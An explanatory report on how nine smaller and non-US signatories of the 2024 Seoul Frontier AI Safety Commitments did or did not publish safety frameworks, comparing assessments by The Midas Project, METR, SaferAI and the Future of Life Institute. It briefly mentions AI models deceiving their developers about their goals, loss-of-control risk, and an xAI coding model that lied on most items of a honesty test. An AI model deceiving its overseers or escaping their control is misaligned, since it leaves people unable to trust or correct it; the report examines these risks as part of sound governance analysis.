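# The Midas Project's Seoul Tracker on smaller and non-US signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments

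## The Seoul promise and how the tracker graded it

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary promises that sixteen AI companies made to the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it will assess severe risks from its most capable models, what level of risk it will not accept, and what it will do if a model reaches that level. The frameworks were due by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. That day, The Midas Project, a US nonprofit that monitors AI companies, launched the Seoul Tracker, a public report card on all sixteen signatories.

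Seven of the sixteen are large American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other nine are Mistral AI, Cohere, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, IBM, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI. Most of the nine are smaller than the American seven, and all but two are based outside the United States.

### What the companies signed

AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policy documents, has the full text in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text is short, with an opening passage, eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes", and a few definitions.

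In the opening passage, companies promise to develop their frontier models responsibly and to demonstrate this "by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the French summit. They may change their approach later, as long as they explain the changes publicly. They also affirm a list of existing good practices, including red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its flaws), protecting unreleased model weights from theft, and rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities.

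Outcome 1, on managing risk, covers paragraphs I to V and contains most of the substance. Under paragraph I, companies assess risks across a model's whole life, including before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. Paragraph II covers risk thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Companies set these thresholds with input from "trusted actors", which can include their home governments, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. They also monitor how close a model is to breaching them. Paragraph III covers the safeguards that keep risk below the thresholds, and paragraph IV covers what happens when a model reaches one. If no safeguard can bring the risk down, companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". In paragraph V, they promise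 to keep investing in all of this.

Outcome 2 is paragraph VI alone, in which companies promise to assign internal roles, responsibilities and resources for keeping the first five commitments. Under Outcome 3, which covers openness, companies promise to disclose publicly how they are implementing the other commitments (paragraph VII) and to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the companies' risks and their adherence to their own frameworks (paragraph VIII).

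The definitions at the end of the commitments limit their scope. Frontier AI means general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and every reference to models in the commitments is to frontier models only. On a strict reading, a company whose best model is a year behind the leaders has promised rather little. The UK government's press release announcing the deal, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, does not include this limit. It says that companies that had not already done so "will each publish safety frameworks". The commitments do not specify what a signatory without a frontier model must do.

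Companies may also withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to an extent "disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share the details with trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate. No outside body decides what counts as disproportionate, so in practice each company decides for itself. But this exception belongs to paragraph VII, on transparency about implementation, and is hard to read as permission to publish no framework at all.

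The commitments carry no penalty for a company that breaks them, and no one is appointed to check compliance. Fortune (2024) called the promise to halt dangerous models a "kill switch" and questioned how effective it could be, since the agreement had no legal weight and defined no specific thresholds. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* recalled that four major developers had agreed at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to give the UK's AI Safety Institute access to their models before release, and that Politico had reported in April 2024 that three of the four had yet to do so. When Computer Weekly asked the UK technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough and when mandatory ones might follow, a spokesperson said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning AI researcher, welcomed the commitments in the government's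 press release but added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

### The nine companies and what they said on signing

Mistral AI is a French developer of general-purpose language models and the top European AI company according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Cohere, a Canadian company, sells language models to businesses. Naver operates South Korea's best-known search engine and trains its own models. Its cloud arm led a consortium in the government's national foundation model project until it was eliminated in January 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Samsung Electronics, also South Korean, is one of the world's largest makers of phones and memory chips and develops AI largely for its own products.

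Two signatories come from Abu Dhabi. G42 is a technology group with interests in data centres and Arabic language models, and the Technology Innovation Institute is a government-backed research centre that releases its Falcon language models openly.

IBM is American and, like Samsung, large. The 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's index of developers' openness, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), lists Granite 3.3 as IBM's flagship model. Inflection AI, the other American company among the nine, is a start-up known for the chatbot Pi. Zhipu AI, now also called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original sixteen. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) ranked this start-up third by market share among China's providers of language models to businesses, and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named Alibaba companies, Tencent and Xiaomi as backers.

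The UK press release quotes six of the nine. Kiril Evtimov, G42's chief technology officer, spoke of "committing to rigorous safety frameworks and transparent governance". Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, called it "imperative that we prioritize the development of robust safety measures". Najwa Aaraj, who led the Technology Innovation Institute, professed belief in trustworthy AI and committed to open-sourcing the institute's language models. Christina Montgomery of IBM praised "effective regulation coupled with corporate accountability".

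Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, came closest to voicing a reservation. He listed misinformation and disinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop as the most pressing concerns, and he wanted companies to focus mostly on the risks "most likely to create problems". The commitments are about severe risks rather than the concerns he listed.

The sixth statement is from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection, who called the commitments "a crucial step forward in managing the most severe risks". Beneath it is the only sentence in the six statements about a company presenting its own framework in France: "We look forward to discussing our safety framework alongside other companies". The page places this sentence under Hoffman's name, but a stray closing quotation mark separates it from the rest of his statement, so it may be from another company whose speaker's name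 was lost in editing. It would be unwise to treat it as a separate pledge by Inflection, and there is little need to, since Inflection's signature already commits it to the same duty.

The release has no statement from Mistral, Naver or Samsung. Samsung's executive chairman, Lee Jae-yong, did address the summit, and The Korea Times (2024) reported his assurance that the company would take part in the international community's efforts.

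### The Midas Project's grades

The Midas Project started in early 2024. On its homepage, it describes itself as a watchdog whose campaigners are mostly unpaid volunteers. Its donation page says it does not accept direct corporate contributions from the industries it monitors, or money from those companies' leaders. Its founder and executive director, Tyler Johnston, announced the tracker on the day of the deadline in a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers.

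Johnston called the report card "one opinionated take" on how good the commitments were on paper and, where evidence existed, in practice, and warned readers, "Don't take the grades too seriously". The tracker follows progress on what the organisation calls five key components of the pledge. Johnston planned to update it as companies released or changed their policies.

The results appeared in a press release nine days later. The Midas Project (2025) gave no company a grade above B-, and gave six an F. Ten of the sixteen had failed to publicly fulfil every component of their promise. The release gives the grade of only one company, Anthropic, which received the B-. It names three of the ten that fell short: Meta, xAI and Mistral. Mistral is the only one of the nine smaller or non-US signatories that the release singles out.

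If ten companies fell short in the first days after the deadline, six did not. Meta and xAI were among the ten, so at most five of the six were large American developers. At least one of the nine smaller and non-US signatories must therefore have met every component in The Midas Project's judgment.

The figures also match those in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. The ITU cited the tracker's finding that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partially complied and six had fallen short. The last two groups make up the ten in the press release, and the number that fell short equals the number of F grades. This shows only that the figures are consistent, since the ITU was repeating the tracker's findings and did not do its own assessment.

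Six companies did everything they had promised, but the highest grade was a B-, so the grades evidently reflect the quality of a framework as well as its existence. The Midas Project judged the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. It credited many of the policies with addressing dangers that AI safety experts had warned about, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that deceive their developers about their goals.

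Johnston's own assessment was gloomier than the press release, finding both compliance and quality "much worse than I would have hoped". Johnston considered two reasons people give for expecting voluntary frameworks to work well. The first is that companies will compete on safety to win talent and public trust, but Johnston saw little urgency or rigour of that kind. The second is that companies will try out different practices so that lawmakers can later adopt the best, but most of the variety Johnston found was "in how vague they can be while claiming to manage risks".

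In a comment from the same month, Johnston objected to escape clauses in two of the American frameworks. Meta promised certain security measures only to the extent that they were "commercially practicable", and Google wrote that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Johnston asked whether policies with such disclaimers fulfil a commitment at all. A stricter or more lenient answer would change several grades, which is one reason to heed the warning about them.

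### What a letter leaves out

A grade like this can quickly show a government or a journalist that the sixteen signatories did not all produce equally serious policies. It is much less useful for finding out what a given company failed to do, because a low grade could reflect either a missing document or one with no real thresholds.

A grade for a written policy also cannot show whether the company will follow it. xAI is the clearest case. In August 2025 it published a framework with an unusually definite rule, which barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published in The Midas Project's own newsletter, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% and argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. The newsletter's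 later criticism of voluntary frameworks draws its cases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Comparable evidence about conduct is scarcer for the nine, and if a company has no framework, outsiders have no rule to check its conduct against.

The nonprofit SaferAI used a finer scale than letter grades in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve published frameworks as percentages. The median was about 18%, and a company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would have scored 54%. Percentages can distinguish companies that would get the same letter grade, but SaferAI's scores exist only for companies that have published something, while the tracker also covered signatories that had published nothing.

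METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models for dangerous capabilities, keeps an index of published frameworks and stresses that inclusion is not an endorsement. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* put the nine companies in three groups. Naver, G42 and Cohere had each published a framework. IBM had published a related summary of its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had published a related safety framework for on-device AI. Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing that METR counted.

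By then there were twenty signatories. Nvidia, the California start-up Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, had joined just before the Paris summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records their addition on 7 February 2025. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve of the twenty had a framework by December, including Nvidia and Magic. That leaves eight, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also gives eight as the number of signatories that had not honoured the promise. The count reaches eight only if IBM's and Samsung's documents do not qualify. The eight include all three Chinese signatories. All but MiniMax and 01.AI are original signatories, and those six all belong to the nine.

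Those six may not be the same companies that received the six F grades. The grades date from February 2025 and the list from December, and a company could have received an F either for a poor framework or for having none.

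## What Naver, G42, Cohere, Samsung and IBM published

Naver published its framework in June 2024, less than a month after the Seoul summit. The other four companies published close to the deadline. G42 announced a framework on 6 February 2025, and IBM published a summary of its AI governance on 7 February. Samsung presented its framework around the time of the Paris summit, and Cohere announced its own on 11 February, a day after the deadline. Of the five, only G42 described in any detail the point at which a severe risk would require a different response.

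### Naver's framework and its 2026 overhaul

Naver (2024) set out to address loss of control, which it defined as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", and misuse, which it defined as people using AI for purposes such as making biochemical weapons. Both are severe risks, and each had its own procedure.

For loss of control, Naver aimed to evaluate frontier systems every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold, using the amount of computing as a rough measure of performance. SaferAI, in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored this provision at 90%, while most of the twelve companies it studied got 10% or less for the same thing. But Naver never specified what result would be unacceptable. The timetable also excludes systems that Naver called "hyperscale" and ranked below frontier. Elsewhere in the document, Naver describes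 its own Korean language model as hyperscale. Read literally, the timetable may never have applied to the company's own models, though Naver may have used the word loosely.

To address misuse risks, Naver sorted systems by purpose (general or special) and by their need for safety guardrails (low or high). Its example of a special purpose was biochemical weaponisation. Naver could release general-purpose systems with a low need and monitor them afterwards, but would withhold those with a high need until it had added safety measures. It would release special-purpose systems with a low need only to authorised users, and would not release those with a high need. A working group decided which issues to raise with the board, and the board or its risk management committee made the final decision.

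Naver's framework does best on paragraph IV of the Seoul text, because it names a case in which the company will not deploy, and on paragraph VI, because it makes clear who decides. It does poorly on paragraph II. The definitions in AGORA's copy of the commitments say that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but nobody outside Naver could tell when a need for guardrails turns from low to high. Paragraph III calls for security controls on unreleased model weights, and Naver described none.

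In July 2026 Naver overhauled the framework. *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (Naver, 2026) shifts the focus from models to the services Naver builds with them, such as its AI shopping agent. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) reports that Song Dae-seop, who leads AI safety policy at Naver, explained the change at a forum in Seoul. He said the problem had grown from making a single model safe to running services that combine various models and reach tens of millions of people. Naver also cited South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026.

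Under the new scheme, Naver asks whether a service falls in a high-impact area as the Act defines it, how widely people will use it, and how far it could affect life and physical safety, economic value or freedom from unjust discrimination. Naver conducts an impact assessment of the riskiest services before launch and keeps evaluating them afterwards, but no category forbids a launch. The text no longer mentions loss of control, biochemical weapons or the three-month cycle.

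Naver did strengthen the organisation behind the new version by setting up a dedicated AI Safety Center in March 2026, and the board still makes the final decision. Naver also publicly explained its turn towards services, as the Seoul text requires. It did not explain why it should stop checking its models for loss of control when it still develops them. On severe risks, Naver's 2024 text was closer to the Seoul commitments than its current one.

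### G42's thresholds

G42 had expert help. METR and SaferAI both contributed to its framework, and both have since assessed it.

G42 monitors models for two hazardous capabilities, help with biological weapons and offensive hacking, and lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as possible additions. METR quotes the biological threshold in its comparison of frameworks. A model crosses it if it enables someone with "only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, or makes it easier to design novel weapons that could do substantially more damage. The meaning of "substantially" is open to argument, but an evaluator could at least design a test around this wording.

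When a model needs more protection, G42 has two sets of safeguards, each with four levels. One covers deployment and ranges from basic measures, through prompt filtering and real-time monitoring, to phased rollouts and adversarial testing. The other protects the model's weights against theft. Only its lowest level, for models with no significant security risks, mentions open-source release, so a model past the biological threshold should not be publicly downloadable.

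G42 evaluates models throughout their life and promises to report the results internally at least every six months. The reports go to its executives and to a Frontier AI Governance Board, made up of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. If a model approaches a threshold, G42 will add safeguards, modify the system's behaviour or limit deployment.

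G42's document covers most of what the Seoul paragraphs ask for. It sets thresholds (II), ties safeguards to them (III) and puts a body in charge (VI). G42 also promises annual external audits and says it will share more detailed information with the UAE government, which meets much of paragraphs VII and VIII. The document is weakest on paragraph IV. METR found conditions in it for halting both deployment and development, but SaferAI scored G42 at 25% or less on having a clear policy of stopping development when safeguards fall short. SaferAI also noted that G42 defined its deployment safeguards in detail for the first three levels but not for the fourth, which would cover the most dangerous models.

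G42 still offers the framework for download, with no sign of a revision. The framework's implementation plan had three phases, with the last beginning after twelve months. If the plan started at publication, the governance board should have been in place by August 2025 and the final phase should have begun in February 2026.

### Cohere's case for enterprise security

Cohere's Secure AI Frontier Model Framework (2025) argued against the kind of framework that G42 had just published.

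Cohere sells to banks, manufacturers, hospitals and public bodies, and argues that a model's danger depends heavily on who can use it, through what product and with what data. A company that gives its staff an AI tool already controls what they may do with it, so the same model would pose different risks in a public chatbot. In Cohere's view, enterprise customers need a model that does not produce harmful outputs and a system that outsiders cannot break into.

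Cohere also argues that studies of catastrophic capabilities are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency", though it accepts that long-term risks deserve attention. In biology, for example, it says existing research examines whether a model gives access to information but neglects the other steps needed to make a weapon, and does not systematically compare models with other tools such as the internet. Cohere therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", and said in its announcement, "We are not focused on speculative risks".

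Cohere's framework covers malicious use, such as writing malware or generating child sexual abuse material, and harm from ordinary use, such as insecure code or a discriminatory summary of a job applicant's résumé. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of each example. It rates malware as low in likelihood, because employers restrict what staff do, but high to very high in severity.

Cohere tests models throughout development and again before launch. It considers a model acceptable if the tests show "no significant regressions compared to our previously launched model versions", and calls this its bright line. The chief executive delegates the final decision to the chief scientist. Cohere's announcement still describes the document as the first published version, and the company does not appear to have published a second.

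Some of this fits the Seoul text well. Under Paragraph I, companies should consider the context in which they deploy a model, and the definitions allow thresholds based on "deployment contexts". Cohere wrote no threshold, although it could have set one suited to its business, such as a capability level above which it would supply a model only to vetted customers.

Cohere also seems to trust customers' controls too much, given how it describes its own business. Many users start with Cohere's API before moving to more elaborate deployments, and Cohere subsidises access for outside researchers. When a customer runs a model privately, Cohere cannot see how people use it and relies on the customer to monitor them. The evidence was thin in early 2025, but METR cites OpenAI's finding that versions of its deep research tool, tested before safeguards were added, were close to giving novices meaningful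 help with known biological threats.

Cohere's framework does not meet the Seoul promise about severe risks. Widespread cybercrime arguably counts as severe, since the Seoul text never defines the term, but even for malware Cohere does not state a level of risk it would refuse to accept. Its bright line compares each model with the previous one, so the previous model's behavior becomes the standard. Cohere could have argued that its models were not frontier models and that the promise hardly applied, but it put "frontier model" in the title and presented the framework as part of its Seoul commitments.

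### A model that helps with a biological weapon

Suppose a company tests a new general-purpose model before release and finds that it gives a beginner real help in making a biological weapon.

Under Naver's 2024 framework, the model would have a high need for guardrails. Because it is general-purpose, Naver would restrict the dangerous capability and withhold the model until the safeguards had proved effective. The working group could take the matter to the board. If the model had been built for a special purpose, Naver would not deploy it. The framework would not require Naver to stop training the model or guard its weights in the meantime.

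The 2026 version is vaguer, and its requirements apply only when Naver puts the model into a service. A general service with a high potential impact needs safety measures suited to its context before launch, and a service in a high-impact area also needs an impact assessment. Naver checks services against its safety standards, and the board could presumably block one that failed, but the published text does not specify those standards.

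G42 would first assess how much help the model gives, and to whom. The model crosses the threshold if it enables a person with an introductory biology background to develop a weapon. G42 would then have to apply stronger deployment and security safeguards, and the governance board would oversee the response. If the safeguards were not enough, G42 would have to limit or halt deployment. An outsider could follow most of these steps on paper, at least until the model reached the fourth level, which is undefined.

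Cohere might never make the finding, because its framework does not call for a test of biological capability. If someone ran one anyway, and the new model helped with requests the previous model had refused, that would count as a regression, which Cohere would have to investigate and fix before launch. If the previous model had been just as helpful, or nobody had tested it, there would be no regression and the bright line would not stop the release. The chief scientist could still refuse to launch, but the framework would not require them to.

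### Why METR left out Samsung and IBM

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is five pages long and concerns AI that runs on consumer devices. Samsung assesses each model's safety with public benchmarks for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability, and compares the results with those of reference models. A red team also attacks the model in an isolated environment. If the testers find a weakness, developers consider remedies such as retraining the model or choosing a safer one, and the testers check again. Samsung's AI Strategy Team manages the process.

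This is sensible product testing, and it covers some of paragraphs I and VI. But the document does not name a severe risk or a level of danger at which Samsung would hold a product back. Samsung's *AI Ethics* page, last updated in June 2026, also describes a governance council that reports important issues to a committee chaired by the chief executive. Its list of risks is longer, but the closest item to helping someone make or use weapons is "dangerous information". Samsung says on the page that it fulfilled its commitments under the "Seoul AI Business Pledge", partly by announcing the framework. The page does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments by name.

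IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025) mentions its Seoul signature in the first sentence. IBM then describes its existing principles, ethics governance framework, systems for tracking data and models, and October 2024 guide to the responsible use of its Granite models. The guide has four steps, from preparing data, through training and evaluation, to continuous improvement. In much of the rest of the statement, IBM argues for open AI, reasoning that someone is more likely to find and fix a model's flaws if more people examine it. IBM presents all this as aligned with the "core objectives" of the Seoul commitments. In the statement, IBM does not list severe risks, set a threshold, or specify what would trigger an evaluation, when it would withhold a model or who would decide. There is no sign of a later version.

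METR was looking for frameworks "intended to evaluate and manage severe AI risks", and IBM's summary is not one. METR gave no explicit reason for leaving out Samsung. A possible reason is that Samsung's document includes a benchmark for toxic language, which does not measure whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

METR's December 2025 comparison checks twelve frameworks, including Cohere's, for nine common elements. G42's has all nine, as do those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Naver's 2024 text has five: deployment safeguards, conditions for halting deployment, a schedule for evaluations, accountability, and a plan for updates. Cohere's has four, and lacks capability thresholds and any conditions for halting deployment or development. Cohere differs from Samsung and IBM mainly in having discussed catastrophic risks, if only to explain why it would not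 build its framework around them, which makes its position easier to examine but gives the public little more protection.

### How SaferAI scored the three frameworks

METR's comparison records whether an element is present. SaferAI tried to measure how much each company had committed to, using 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas. It borrowed the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and described them as an aspiration that no AI company yet meets. Companies could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% on each criterion, and firm promises earned more than phrases like "may consider". Researchers drafted the scores, and two colleagues reviewed them all for consistency.

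Anthropic came top with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The scores for Naver, G42 and Cohere are below, with Anthropic's for comparison.

| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
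| Median of twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

G42 came third overall, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, largely because of its governance scores, which included 90% for its governance board and 90% for external audits. Governance was also Naver's strongest area, helped by a score of 90% for board oversight, equal to OpenAI's and the highest of the twelve. The 2026 overhaul of Naver's framework kept the board oversight but dropped the evaluation timetable, so Naver's 10% applies to a text that the company has since moved away from.

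Despite its low total score, Cohere had the clearest method of any company for ranking risks by likelihood and severity, as one would expect from its emphasis on evidence. But it scored 0% for its approach to evaluating dangerous capabilities, and SaferAI found its rules for release decisions vague.

All these figures measure written commitments, not practice, and SaferAI acknowledges that they may underrate a company that does careful work but writes little about it. SaferAI checked whether a framework describes a process but could not tell whether the process is any good, so a company could earn credit for a threshold set too high to catch anything.

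G42's result needs particular care because SaferAI disclosed that it had contributed to the framework it was scoring. METR, which found all nine elements in the same document, had also helped with it. Organisations with firm views on what a framework should contain would naturally rate one they helped shape above one written without them. SaferAI also raises the possibility that companies away from the frontier may write more ambitious documents because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42's promised audits and transparency reports would test that better than its score does.

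## Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection and Technology Innovation Institute after the missed deadline

Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute had no safety framework when the deadline passed, and METR still listed none from them ten months later. METR (2025) counted twelve developers with a framework in March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, and its December list has the same twelve names. xAI replaced its draft framework with a finished version between the two lists.

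The four have spoken about safety, but most of what they have published concerns other subjects, such as child protection or the terms of use for a model. Zhipu says it has plans that it keeps internal.

### Mistral's doubts about severe risk

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, publicly doubted the premise of the Seoul commitments before the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) collects several of his interviews. In one from 2024, he argued that the discussion of existential risk, including the claim that language models can help people make biological weapons, was ill defined and had little scientific evidence behind it. That year he also dismissed talk of artificial general intelligence as "about creating God". Help with biological weapons is one of the main dangers that the published frameworks address, so Mistral had promised a document about risks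 that its chief executive largely did not believe in.

His view has changed little. In February 2026 he told Le Monde that warnings about extreme risks were often "distraction tactics", and that he worried more about AI's influence on how people think and vote. He also suspects large companies of exaggerating the danger to win rules that would shut out smaller rivals, which a small company has reason to fear. But the Seoul text let each company set its own thresholds, so Mistral could have met much of the promise with a short framework explaining why it thought these risks were remote and what evidence would change its mind.

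Mistral has published safety material on other subjects. Mistral AI's *Child abuse prevention* commits the company to principles for preventing the use of its models for child sexual abuse. In April 2026 it issued a policy paper on European AI that calls for more investment, easier hiring and simpler regulation. Its closest release to a safeguard against severe risk is a small moderation model from August 2026, designed to screen text and images in users' prompts and a model's answers against a policy the operator writes. A business could use it to block dangerous requests, but customers choose whether to install it, and it doesn't determine when Mistral itself would hold back a model.

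A Mistral framework would most likely come from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which Mistral has signed and which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute looked for evidence up to 3 June 2026 and recorded Mistral's framework as "not published", and there has been no sign of one since. Mistral may have written a framework for regulators without making it public, but that would not meet its Seoul commitment to publish one.

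### Mistral's F and its reply

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. Its index is a twice-yearly report card in which outside experts grade companies in six areas, mainly on public evidence. In the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers considered 37 indicators for nine companies. Mistral came last, with an F and a score of 0.33 out of 4.3. It received an F in five areas and a D- in the sixth, information sharing. It did not answer the institute's survey.

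Mistral replied in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute's approach penalises open-source efforts like its own. Mistral releases model weights, so businesses can decide how to fine-tune and deploy its models and can add the controls their setting requires. It also argued that the index overlooks the danger of "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else", and that open models that anyone can scrutinise are the check on that concentration of power.

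This has some merit. One of the 37 indicators covers whether a developer prevents people from fine-tuning away a model's safeguards, which is very hard for a company that releases its weights. Outsiders can also test an open model without permission, whereas the reviewers found that almost no company, open or closed, gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Axios added that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. A company that rejects those concerns was unlikely to score well on existential safety. But five other companies also got an F in that area, and without it Mistral would still have four Fs and a D-.

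Openness does not explain the missing framework, though. OpenAI told the institute that it had fine-tuned gpt-oss, its own open-weight model, on biological and cyber tasks to estimate the worst that others could do with it, and had published the findings. A framework for open models could require that kind of test before release. The case for a framework is arguably stronger for open models than for closed ones, because no developer can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Leaving the controls to customers may work well when the customer is a bank, but it also leaves them to anyone who wants to misuse the model.

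Mistral could also have argued that the Seoul commitments did not apply to its models because they cover only frontier models. Its place in the index does not prove that its models are at the frontier, since the institute includes at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral did not make this argument in the statement that Axios quoted.

### Zhipu and the Chinese commitments

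In December 2024, two months before the deadline, Zhipu and sixteen other Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu was the only one of them that had also signed in Seoul. The China Academy for Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under China's industry ministry, announced the commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry consortium that the ministry guides, led the effort.

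*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, compared the Seoul commitments with the Chinese ones and found strong similarities and some identical language. Under both, companies promise to red-team their models, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and set up internal structures responsible for safety. Singer thought the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one. The Chinese commitments go further on protecting data and critical infrastructure, and they include a specific line on open-source projects.

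The main difference is that the Seoul commitments centre on thresholds, or red lines. Singer did not find the same focus in the Chinese text, and suggested that Beijing might see red lines as too restrictive when it wanted to show that it was embracing AI. A version of the Chinese text updated in July 2025 does ask companies to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines", in the Future of Life Institute's translation. A baseline might become a threshold if a company published it and tied it to a release decision. Signing the Chinese commitments does neither, so Zhipu could not fulfil its Seoul promise by signing them.

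The Chinese commitments may still carry more weight at home than a voluntary pledge would in the United States. Singer pointed out that the alliance's industry pledge and recommendations from 2019 and 2020 became the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

### Zhipu's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) gave Zhipu an F, with 0.62 points. Only DeepSeek scored lower among the seven companies in that edition. The institute's first recommendation to Zhipu was to publish the framework it had promised in Seoul.

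The institute cautioned that it had scored both Chinese companies on self-governance and information-sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture than in the United States or Britain. It added that China already had rules for advanced AI and so relied less on companies to govern themselves, while the American and British governments had passed no such regulation on frontier AI.

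This is a fair reason to judge Zhipu leniently for not publishing a whistleblowing policy, for example. It is a weaker excuse for the missing framework, because Zhipu had chosen to promise two foreign governments that it would produce one. The Chinese rules are also no substitute for a framework. Measures from 2023 require providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content, retrain or adjust their models where necessary, and report incidents to the authorities, but the Future of Life Institute noted in 2026 that they are not directly tied to catastrophic events. The institute identified no binding Chinese rule on how a company should treat the risks it finds, only a voluntary standard and policy guidance.

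Zhipu's grade rose to a D in the winter 2025 edition and fell to a D-, with 0.88 points, in summer 2026, placing it fifth of nine, ahead of xAI. The indicators and some of the reviewers had changed, so changes between editions are less informative than the gap between Zhipu and the leaders. By 2026 Chinese regulation was helping Zhipu's grade. The institute gave reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules that applied in each area, and concluded that Zhipu's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". The reviewers called it "complete passivity" to rely entirely on government guidance as a strategy for highly advanced AI.

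Zhipu did at least answer the survey, unlike Mistral and the other two Chinese companies. It chose the option saying that it had not yet officially published a safety framework. It claimed to have an internal plan for keeping advanced AI safe and controllable, but said it was withholding the plan because the field was moving fast and many uncertainties remained. That would be a reason to publish a first version and revise it, as other signatories have done.

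Other answers suggest that Zhipu already has parts of a framework. It reported a formal emergency plan with a threshold for triggering a response, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. It also said it had tested its ability to withdraw a model worldwide within twelve hours, had run a live drill in the past year, and had contacts ready at government agencies. The institute cannot verify any of this, and the threshold is not public.

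Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, has been more outspoken than the company. In October 2025 he signed an open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. None of the other eight companies' leaders signed. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the letter, counts signatures in its own index, so Zhang's signature probably helped Zhipu's grade.

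### Z.ai delays a model without a framework

Zhipu, by then operating abroad as Z.ai, soon faced the kind of decision a safety framework is meant to govern. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned on 14 August that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying an open release. Z.ai listed several safeguards, including screening risky requests and training the model to refuse malicious tasks.

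Z.ai then released the weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model had no meaningful safeguards against misuse, though they were writing for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai.

The delay is better evidence of concern about severe risk than anything Zhipu had published. Z.ai announced that it would wait two weeks, but it had published no threshold that outsiders could use to judge whether the safeguards were good enough by then, or what result would have kept the weights private for longer. If the missing framework had set one, Anthropic's criticism would have tested Z.ai against its own standard instead of being one company's opinion of another's product.

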